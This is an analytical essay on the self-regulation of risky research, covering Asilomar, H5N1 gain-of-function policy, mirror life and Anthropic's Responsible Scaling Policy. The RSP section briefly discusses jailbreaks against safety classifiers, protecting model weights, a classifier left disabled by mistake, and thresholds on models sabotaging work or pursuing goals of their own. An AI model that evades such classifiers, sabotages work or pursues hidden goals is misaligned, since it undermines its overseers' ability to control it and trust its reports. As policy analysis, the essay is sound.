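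Roy Curtiss's laboratory at the University of Alabama had built χ1776, a strain that could grow only if researchers supplied diaminopimelic acid and either thymine or a related compound. It was also highly sensitive to bile. *Safety by design* reports that it could not colonise the guts of mammals even with no other microbes to compete against. Grace found that the disabled *E. coli* of the period were less crippled than people had believed. Both findings can be true, since bacteria can survive in the gut without colonising it. Singer pointed out that even ordinary K-12, which does not normally settle there, stays alive on its way through and might pass its DNA to other bacteria.

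The guidelines also forbade more kinds of work than the Summary Statement. They added bans on releasing any recombinant organism into the environment, making plant diseases more severe or able to infect more species, and giving microbes a resistance that could make a useful drug less effective. The reason for the ban had also changed. Singer conceded that P4 and a well-disabled host might contain such organisms, but the damage would be too great if containment failed. British rules of the same year did not ban any experiment outright.

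The guidelines were not law and at first bound only research that the NIH supported. Other federal agencies then required their own grantees to comply (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Applicants had to estimate the hazard of their work and describe the containment, and NIH reviewers checked both. Companies were free to ignore these rules, but David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, told Grace that every company obeyed every recommendation of the NIH committee. Grace attributes this to companies' strong incentives to comply and to their having more money for safety than universities had.

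### Why the rules loosened

The NIH wrote in 1976 that there was no known case of recombinant DNA technology creating a hazardous agent. It argued that such cases would be rare because a foreign gene is usually a burden to a bacterium, so the altered strain should grow more slowly than its natural competitors and die out. The NIH calculated that a strain that began as 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly would fall to one in a million in about 200 generations, or just over a week if a generation lasts an hour. The argument doesn't cover antibiotic resistance genes, which help bacteria wherever people use the drug and which the 1974 letter had put first on its list.

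Over the next several years researchers made a huge number of recombinants, and Berg told Grace that nothing of serious consequence happened. Biologists also learned that microbes routinely take up foreign DNA in nature, so gene-splicing was less novel than it had seemed. Curtiss, who had supported the moratorium, came to see experiments with the K-12 strain as harmless and called for looser rules, according to the National Library of Medicine. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them. Researchers gave up χ1776 for strains that were easier to work with.

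Grace's interviewees disagreed about how much of the system was left by 2015. Berg said that the general guidelines were gone and that the NIH committee mainly oversaw gene therapy. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, said that the recommendations were still in effect and that experiments still needed approval, a biosafety level and disabled hosts. Berg was probably closer to the truth about routine work, but the framework survived. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that institutions with NIH funding must still comply with the guidelines, which the NIH has relaxed in some areas and extended in others.

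### Did the caution work?

People draw opposite lessons from this history. Imperiale and Casadevall call it "a remarkable success story", though they think the fears were "greatly overstated". Watson soon concluded that there was no danger and that everyone should get on with their experiments.

The absence of accidents doesn't show whether containment was needed, since harmless organisms and good containment would both produce it. The period after the rules loosened is better evidence. If containment had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have appeared once schools were splicing genes and laboratories had dropped the most heavily disabled hosts. It did not, so the organisms were probably safe all along. Grace likewise concludes that the dangers were "close to non-existent" and that the conference therefore averted little or nothing. The evidence is weaker for the most dangerous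 experiments, because they stayed under tighter control.

That doesn't make the caution a mistake in 1974. Scientists still dispute whether their predecessors should have known better, and Grace found neither strong evidence of a near miss nor a strong argument for safety that people had overlooked. The seven months between the letter and the conference held up only a narrow set of experiments, a delay worth accepting even if the chance of a contagious, cancer-causing bacterium was tiny. The later wait for certified hosts is harder to defend, because it held up more work while the evidence was becoming more reassuring. In a 1977 television interview quoted by Distillations, Berg said that speaking out had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would do if he had the choice again.

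Grace also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm. If it would destroy civilisation, they delay the destruction by about a month. Middling precautions therefore help a lot against recoverable accidents but very little against an existential risk. The Asilomar scientists did rule out a few experiments, which suggests that they could have ruled out more. Grace doubts that they would have halted a large part of their field on suspicion alone, because many wanted to continue their work and some believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

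The Asilomar rules were useful even if the feared organisms posed no danger, because they forced researchers new to microbiology to learn how to handle microbes. Gene-splicing had attracted chemists and others who had never learned this, and their habits shocked experienced microbiologists. Both Berg and Church told Grace that better physical safety in laboratories was among the conference's most important results.

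### Scientists as judges of their own work

Most of the people who set the rules wanted to do the experiments. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that their colleagues tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the debate, admitted he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. The scientists also wanted to keep outsiders from regulating them. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as writing that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". When one working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organisers declined to publish its view at length. The historian Sheldon Krimsky suspected they wanted to avoid a damaging show of disagreement.

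Cohen and Boyer had the opposite complaint. Boyer called the conference "a nightmare", and Cohen said that people with contrary views had been afraid to voice them. But the two had a stake in the matter too. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in 1974, and Berg learned of it only a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

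Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Krimsky objected that the participants had looked only at experiments they wanted to do and had ignored commercial use and misuse. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight because the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, even though a treaty banning biological weapons was about to take effect. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme.

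In his interview with Grace, Berg replied that the participants had felt they had no control over germ warfare and that it seemed better to deal with the immediate problem than with every ethical dilemma at once. He and Baltimore thought the meeting had succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and Berg added that the many journalists there had stopped it from looking like a secret gathering. These are fair answers to the charge that the agenda was too narrow, but they don't address the conflict of interest, because the journalists had no part in making the decision they reported.

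In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council banned recombinant DNA research and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules around Boston made the commercial biotechnology industry possible. The area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, so scientists' fear of outside regulation was probably exaggerated, at least there.

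In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, and the organisers tried to correct the earlier omissions. They invited social scientists, policymakers, activists and Indigenous participants, and put biological weapons on the programme. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) lists four other themes, including synthetic cells and the use of AI in biology. With so many subjects and interests, the participants could not agree on a single set of rules as their predecessors had. Instead they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of about 30 people. Cobb reports that the entreaties contained little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, the subject of pauses in virology, although the organisers had raised the issue.

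### The Asilomar AI Principles

AI researchers had already followed the biologists' example by meeting at Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risk, brought them there with economists, lawyers and philosophers. The group adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

The principle on risk resembles the 1975 rule. It requires the risks of AI systems, especially catastrophic or existential ones, to be "subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Another principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. A third is that developers should cooperate so that competition doesn't lead them to cut corners on safety.

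The Summary Statement specified which cabinet to use for which DNA and which experiments not to do yet. The AI principles set no containment levels, listed no experiments that had to wait, and let developers decide what counted as strict. A biologist who ignored the NIH guidelines could lose a grant, but a company that signed the AI principles and then ignored them faced no penalty.

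## Enhanced pathogens and mirror life

In 2011 virologists worked under firmer rules than the Asilomar AI principles, because laboratories were graded by biosafety level and funders could withdraw a grant. But no rule required anyone to decide beforehand whether an experiment to make a deadly virus more contagious should go ahead. The United States wrote such rules only after two groups had done these experiments, and has rewritten them several times since. By contrast, scientists asked for a ban on mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules, when they thought nobody would be able to make such an organism for at least ten years.

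### The H5N1 moratorium

By 2011 H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. That year two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made strains that could pass between mammals. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses should worry health agencies. The NIH helped fund the work. Critics feared that the new strains would escape, or that someone would recreate them from the published methods.

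The first argument was over whether to publish the research, because the viruses already existed. In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. The board changed its mind after reading revised versions of the two papers, and both appeared in full in mid-2012.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes it as voluntary. Like the biologists' moratorium of 1974, it held without enforcement. The researchers ended it in January 2013 but said nobody should resume the work in a country that had not yet decided on its conditions. The United States published its conditions for H5N1 research a month later.

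The US government had already issued a broader policy in March 2012. *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012) explains that it covered 15 listed pathogens and toxins. If a project might make one of them more lethal or transmissible, the agency funding it had to review the risks and could classify the research or stop paying for it. A list is easy to apply, but it does not cover a pathogen that nobody thought to include.

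### The funding pause of 2014

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers already funded for such work to pause voluntarily. The measure halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

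The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework. Review now applied to proposals expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", one that an experiment had made more dangerous and that would probably spread uncontrollably and cause severe disease. The funding agency identified these proposals, and a department panel weighed their risks against their benefits and could recommend safeguards as a condition of the grant. Agencies sent the panel only a handful of projects over the next several years.

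### Two estimates of the same risk

During the pause, researchers tried to put numbers on the danger. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated

expected deaths = (chance of a laboratory infection) × (chance that it spreads worldwide) × (deaths if it does).

They based the first term on American records from high-containment laboratories, which showed four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. They took the second from outbreak models, whose results ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. The expected toll was between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Most of that range reflects uncertainty about how deadly the virus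 would be.

Fouchier's reply, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), put the chance of a pandemic from his own laboratory at less than once in 33 billion years. That is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, three million to thirty million times lower than the estimate it was answering.

The gap arises mainly because Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average across laboratories, while Fouchier adjusted that average for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. He pointed out that none of the infections in the American records came from a virus. He further reduced his estimate of the chance that someone would catch the virus or pass it on, because his staff worked with sealed equipment and respirators, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and could be given antiviral drugs and quarantined after an exposure. He also thought the altered virus would kill far fewer people than the record of confirmed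 H5N1 cases implied.

The absence of viral infections supports only a small part of the reduction. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, zero infections would show with 95% confidence only that the infection rate was below about 0.15% per laboratory-year. With a 5% chance of spread, that still allows a risk more than two million times Fouchier's figure, so the rest of the reduction has to come from the precautions. Multiplying their effects assumes that they fail independently, but one mistake can defeat several at once. In early 2014, a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a sample of mild flu with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory, where nobody expected a dangerous virus. Nobody fell ill, but people who don't know they are handling H5N1 have no reason to take the precautions designed for it.

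Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure has weaknesses too. Four infections are a small sample, and a specialised flu laboratory may well be ten or a hundred times safer than the average laboratory. If so, their lowest estimate would fall to between 20 and 200 expected deaths a year, which is still a lot for one laboratory.

The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to the colliders can also be applied to Fouchier's estimate. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that his argument is wrong, and that if it is, the true risk is 0.01% a year. This possibility adds a risk of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate. For a pandemic that kills 20 million people, that means two expected deaths per laboratory-year. That is far fewer than 2,000, but someone would still have to justify them.

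The NIH commissioned a much longer study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which reported in 2016. It mostly compared the risk of altered strains with the risk of natural ones, because the data on human error in laboratories were too poor to estimate absolute probabilities. The government therefore wrote its 2017 framework without an agreed estimate of the danger or a numerical limit.

### What "reasonably anticipated" covers

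The decision under the framework depended on a judgement, made before an experiment, about what the experiment could reasonably be expected to produce. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in January 2023 that the health department had given agencies no standard for making that judgement.

In 2016, while the funding pause was still in force, an internal NIH committee made a much-disputed decision to allow bat coronavirus experiments planned at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Its members relied on assumptions and avoided deeper checks, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the agency. The NIH said in 2021 that the work fell outside the rules because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. It had still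 told the grantee, EcoHealth Alliance, to report at once if an altered virus grew much faster than expected. Some mice later became sicker than expected, and the NIH said that EcoHealth had reported this late, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses were too distantly related to the cause of Covid-19 to have been its source. But the case exposed a gap in the rules' wording, which did not cover dangerous results that nobody had anticipated.

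It is also unclear what an "enhanced" virus should be compared with. In 2022 researchers at Boston University reported that a coronavirus they had made killed 80% of infected mice. One of its parent strains killed all the mice infected with it and the other killed none, so the new virus was less deadly than one parent and deadlier than the other. The university's safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. Officials at the NIH's infectious disease institute said the researchers should have consulted them first, and the university replied that it had no duty to do so.

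In May 2024 the U.S. Government merged the earlier rules into a single policy. The policy kept "reasonably anticipated" as the trigger but defined it to mean that experts in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This excluded outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely. The definition helps, although two experts can still disagree about whether a 1% chance is trivial.

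The new rules covered more studies than the old ones but fewer than the previous year's proposal would have, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that institutions receiving any federal money for life sciences were to apply similar oversight to their privately funded work.

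### From review to a ban on funding

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts found the order vague and too broad, while Lipsitch gave it cautious support. In June the NIH announced that it would end funding for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend funding for the rest, according to a University of Maine summary. In September Reason (2025) noted that the deadline for the new policy had passed and that the NIH still seemed to be funding risky virology.

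The U.S. Government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It drops the lists of pathogens and covers any biological agent. Research counts as dangerous if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment or the revival of an extinct pathogen. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous research. If research might meet this definition, a single independent board has to review it first.

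Under the 2017 framework, enough safeguards could make a risky experiment acceptable. Now the safeguards have to ensure that the dangerous experiment does not happen at all. Private funders can still choose the older approach. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, drew up NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* with Lipsitch among the contributors. It uses "reasonably anticipated" as a trigger and would let funders support work that could cause widespread harm if four conditions hold:

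- the researchers can do it safely, securely and responsibly;
- they have minimised the remaining risk;
- they can expect substantial public health benefits soon, with a plausible plan to share them fairly around the world;
- no safer research would achieve the same end.

The American ban is less absolute than it looks, because its definition of banned research takes benefits into account. A footnote calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against its possible harm to society. Two institutions could therefore agree on what an experiment would produce and still disagree about whether it is banned. The policy also reuses the "non-trivial likelihood" test from 2024, but attaches it to the phrase "has the potential". It doesn't define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned research from research that needs a review.

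Researchers judge their own work first, as they did after Asilomar, but more people check them. They must state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition, and their institution must certify the answer. The board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If a project unexpectedly turns dangerous, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to do so can lose current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. A researcher who flags a harmless project faces more paperwork and a review of about 90 days, so cautious researchers will flag too much or choose another subject.

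That is the critics' main worry. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, but in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* he said the results could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". The projects already on hold suggest that "too restrictive" is a real possibility. About 40 remained suspended in September 2026, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of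 a sudden pandemic.

The government had until 18 October 2026 to set up the board and until 17 November to publish detailed guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects must wait for both. The ban does not cover privately funded work at institutions without federal money, and the government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop that work. The ban also excludes purely computational research, including using software to design new agents, unless it involves a country or entity of concern. AI companies' own thresholds for help with biological weapons cover some of this research.

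In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposed replacing the agency's recombinant DNA guidelines, which grew out of Asilomar, with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce requirements for low-risk work.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost only one form of each. Its amino acids are left-handed and its sugars right-handed, according to the WHO. Chemists can already make some reversed molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, and nobody has built one.

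In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, the geneticist George Church, and Inglesby. Some had once hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. The group feared that immune systems and natural predators, which recognise other organisms partly by the shape of their molecules, might fail to stop mirror bacteria. They could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. A 299-page technical report set out the analysis.

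They judged the capability to be at least a decade away and thought that it would need large investments and major technical advances. Zimmer (2024) gave the timescale as "within a few decades". They asked for several measures:

- no one should permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders should say that they will not pay for it;
- authorities should prevent the production of a complete mirror genome, or of a full set of mirror proteins;
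- governments should consider monitoring sales of certain mirror ingredients and passing further laws.

They wanted no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules for drugs and research, and they wanted most work on ordinary synthetic cells to continue. Scientists could also study how to detect mirror bacteria and defend against them, as long as they did not build the bacteria or their key components.

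The ban would apply even to bacteria with built-in safeguards. Adamala and colleagues accepted that someone might weaken a mirror bacterium, as biologists had weakened *E. coli* after Asilomar, but argued that others could then fairly easily undo the change or use the same method to make a bacterium without it. Defences such as new antibiotics would protect only some places and species. A rule could therefore work only before anyone creates mirror bacteria.

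A ban at that stage would sacrifice little, because mirror bacteria have few foreseeable uses and chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. Even a very small probability of disaster therefore justifies it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the co-authors don't believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so the ban would not end any current project. In 2012, by contrast, virologists studying how flu spreads already had projects under way.

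Official bodies have mostly accepted the warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal, quoted by Think Global Health, that puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead: nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum to set "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible, in a brief summarised by the United Nations University.

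The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. But no government had passed a law against creating them by September, 虎嗅网 reported. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* advised the United States to work with China and choose openness over secrecy, because the materials and skills are available worldwide and a secret programme could start the race everyone wants to avoid.

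Scientists disagree more about the strength of the evidence and about the steps that come before a living cell. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisory committee members co-wrote the warning. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the participants' individual views. Romy Chakraborty thought it "currently premature" to identify measures for reducing the risk. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was missing, including evidence on how mirror organisms would compete with natural ones. Nicholas Adams suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism.

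These are good reasons to doubt the worst scenario, but weaker reasons to leave the creation of mirror bacteria unregulated. If natural barriers make them impossible, a ban on making them would do no harm. The doubts are a stronger argument against restricting earlier steps, because that could hold back useful research. One participant, Andrew Ellington, suggested that making a mirror ribosome, the machinery that builds a cell's proteins, might be a red line. Others thought major technical obstacles could still lie between a mirror ribosome and a living cell. James Smith, who co-wrote the warning, wanted unambiguous technical milestones at which work would stop while people assessed the evidence.

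The participants did not settle on such milestones. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) still called mirror life strictly hypothetical, but added that preventing it was proving harder than one might expect. The American funding ban mentions only creating mirror organisms, so it does not clearly cover a laboratory that makes the components for another purpose.

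## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy to deal with catastrophic risks from its own work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls it the first framework of its kind and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The policy matched stronger safeguards to greater estimated danger, as the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA did, but Anthropic wrote the rule itself, judged its own compliance and could change the text. It had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. In February of that year it dropped the central promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

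### AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level paired a degree of danger with a set of safeguards:

- ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that gave little more practical help than a search engine. Anthropic put the Claude of 2023 here.
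- ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree.
- ASL-4 and above were for later models. Anthropic left these levels largely undefined until it knew more.

The policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not comply with the safety procedures for a level. Scaling means training more powerful models, so the commitment covered training as well as release.

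Anthropic planned to test its models at least every three months, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, so that it would know when a model was nearing a threshold. It also wanted a buffer, so that a model that passed would still be safe with six times more effective compute. After a year, Anthropic (2026) reported on its compliance. One round of tests was three days late, which hardly matters. But the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and Anthropic had no method for predicting it with confidence. Without a buffer, a model could cross a threshold during training before anyone had prepared the safeguards.

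Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically, and only prompted more testing. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level before building models at the current one. Anthropic gave sensible reasons for these changes, but each left more to the company's judgement.

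The promise to pause also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and Anthropic would add little to the risk.

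### The third level in operation

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. The relevant threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models but could not rule it out in Opus 4, so it applied the stricter safeguards without having established that the model had reached the threshold.

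The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Vetted users, such as some scientists, could get exemptions. To find "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to give forbidden answers, Anthropic also attacked its own system and paid outsiders who found weaknesses. Other measures protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic's 2024 plans included requiring several people to approve access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

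Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement. ASL-3 had never required protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees under a government's control. Version 2.2 stopped requiring protection against any sophisticated or state-compromised insider. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. This ranking of risks is plausible, but one employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. The timing also weakens Anthropic's case, since it relaxed the requirement just before having to meet it.

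In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for almost a year on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, because a label marked the traffic as internal. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's admission that its February safety report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The harm was probably small, because these were contractors doing paid work. But for months Anthropic believed that a required safeguard was fully in place when it wasn't, and an outside judge who relied on its reports would have believed the same.

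### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic (2026) reported mixed results from the earlier versions when it released version 3.0 in February 2026. It said that the need to meet ASL-3 had pushed its staff to build better classifiers, at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such frameworks.

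Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but nobody could tell when a model had crossed one. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study finishes, more powerful models have been released.

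The higher levels also looked too demanding for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard of protection for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice when a model had crossed a high threshold. Anthropic made that declaration itself, and making it would have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. Its handling of automated research shows how this could matter. Under the old policy, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling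 this out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later version 3.0 abolished the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic did some of the work anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the threshold itself gave little protection because it was removed when it was about to apply.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

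| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new weapons far more damaging than Covid-19 | Extend protection of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against state-level theft |
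| Being trusted and capable enough to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Argue strongly that the models will not do this |
| Automating research in key fields, including AI | Keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and pursue security research, better tests and outside review | Argue strongly that no user, insider or model is likely to cause catastrophe |

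Most of the policy's earlier aims now appear in the right-hand column, which is not binding on anyone. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. But it stopped listing the controls that future models would need, saying that fixed lists were too rigid. A developer must instead make what amounts to a safety case. No outside body yet decides whether that case is good enough, though Anthropic says one should exist.

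Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the lost promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Anthropic has met some of them, including a goal to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early. The goals are worthwhile, but Anthropic faces only some embarrassment if it misses one.

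Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk. The report must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the same risk anyway, the report also needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint board members.

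External review is required only when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete report and may publish their criticisms.

Anthropic has also tried voluntary outside reviews, which can find weaknesses but give reviewers no power to stop a model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the part of the February report on automated research. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence but did not think the original evidence was enough on its own. They wanted larger staff surveys with better questions, and indicators that would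 give earlier warning.

### The commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains what remains of the promise to pause. It applies to "highly capable" models, those above the automated-research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
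- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match their overall level of safety and delay until it does.

Anthropic also commits, for all models, to making a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable. It will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

Both promises to delay require strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which those companies have strong reasons to keep secret. The promises also don't cover the most likely situation, in which several developers are closely matched and at least one is careless. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which permits a pause but does not require one.

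### When is AI research automated?

The threshold for automated research matters most, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger sooner. In version 3.0, a model crossed this threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress. Version 3.1 defined the threshold by the rate of progress.

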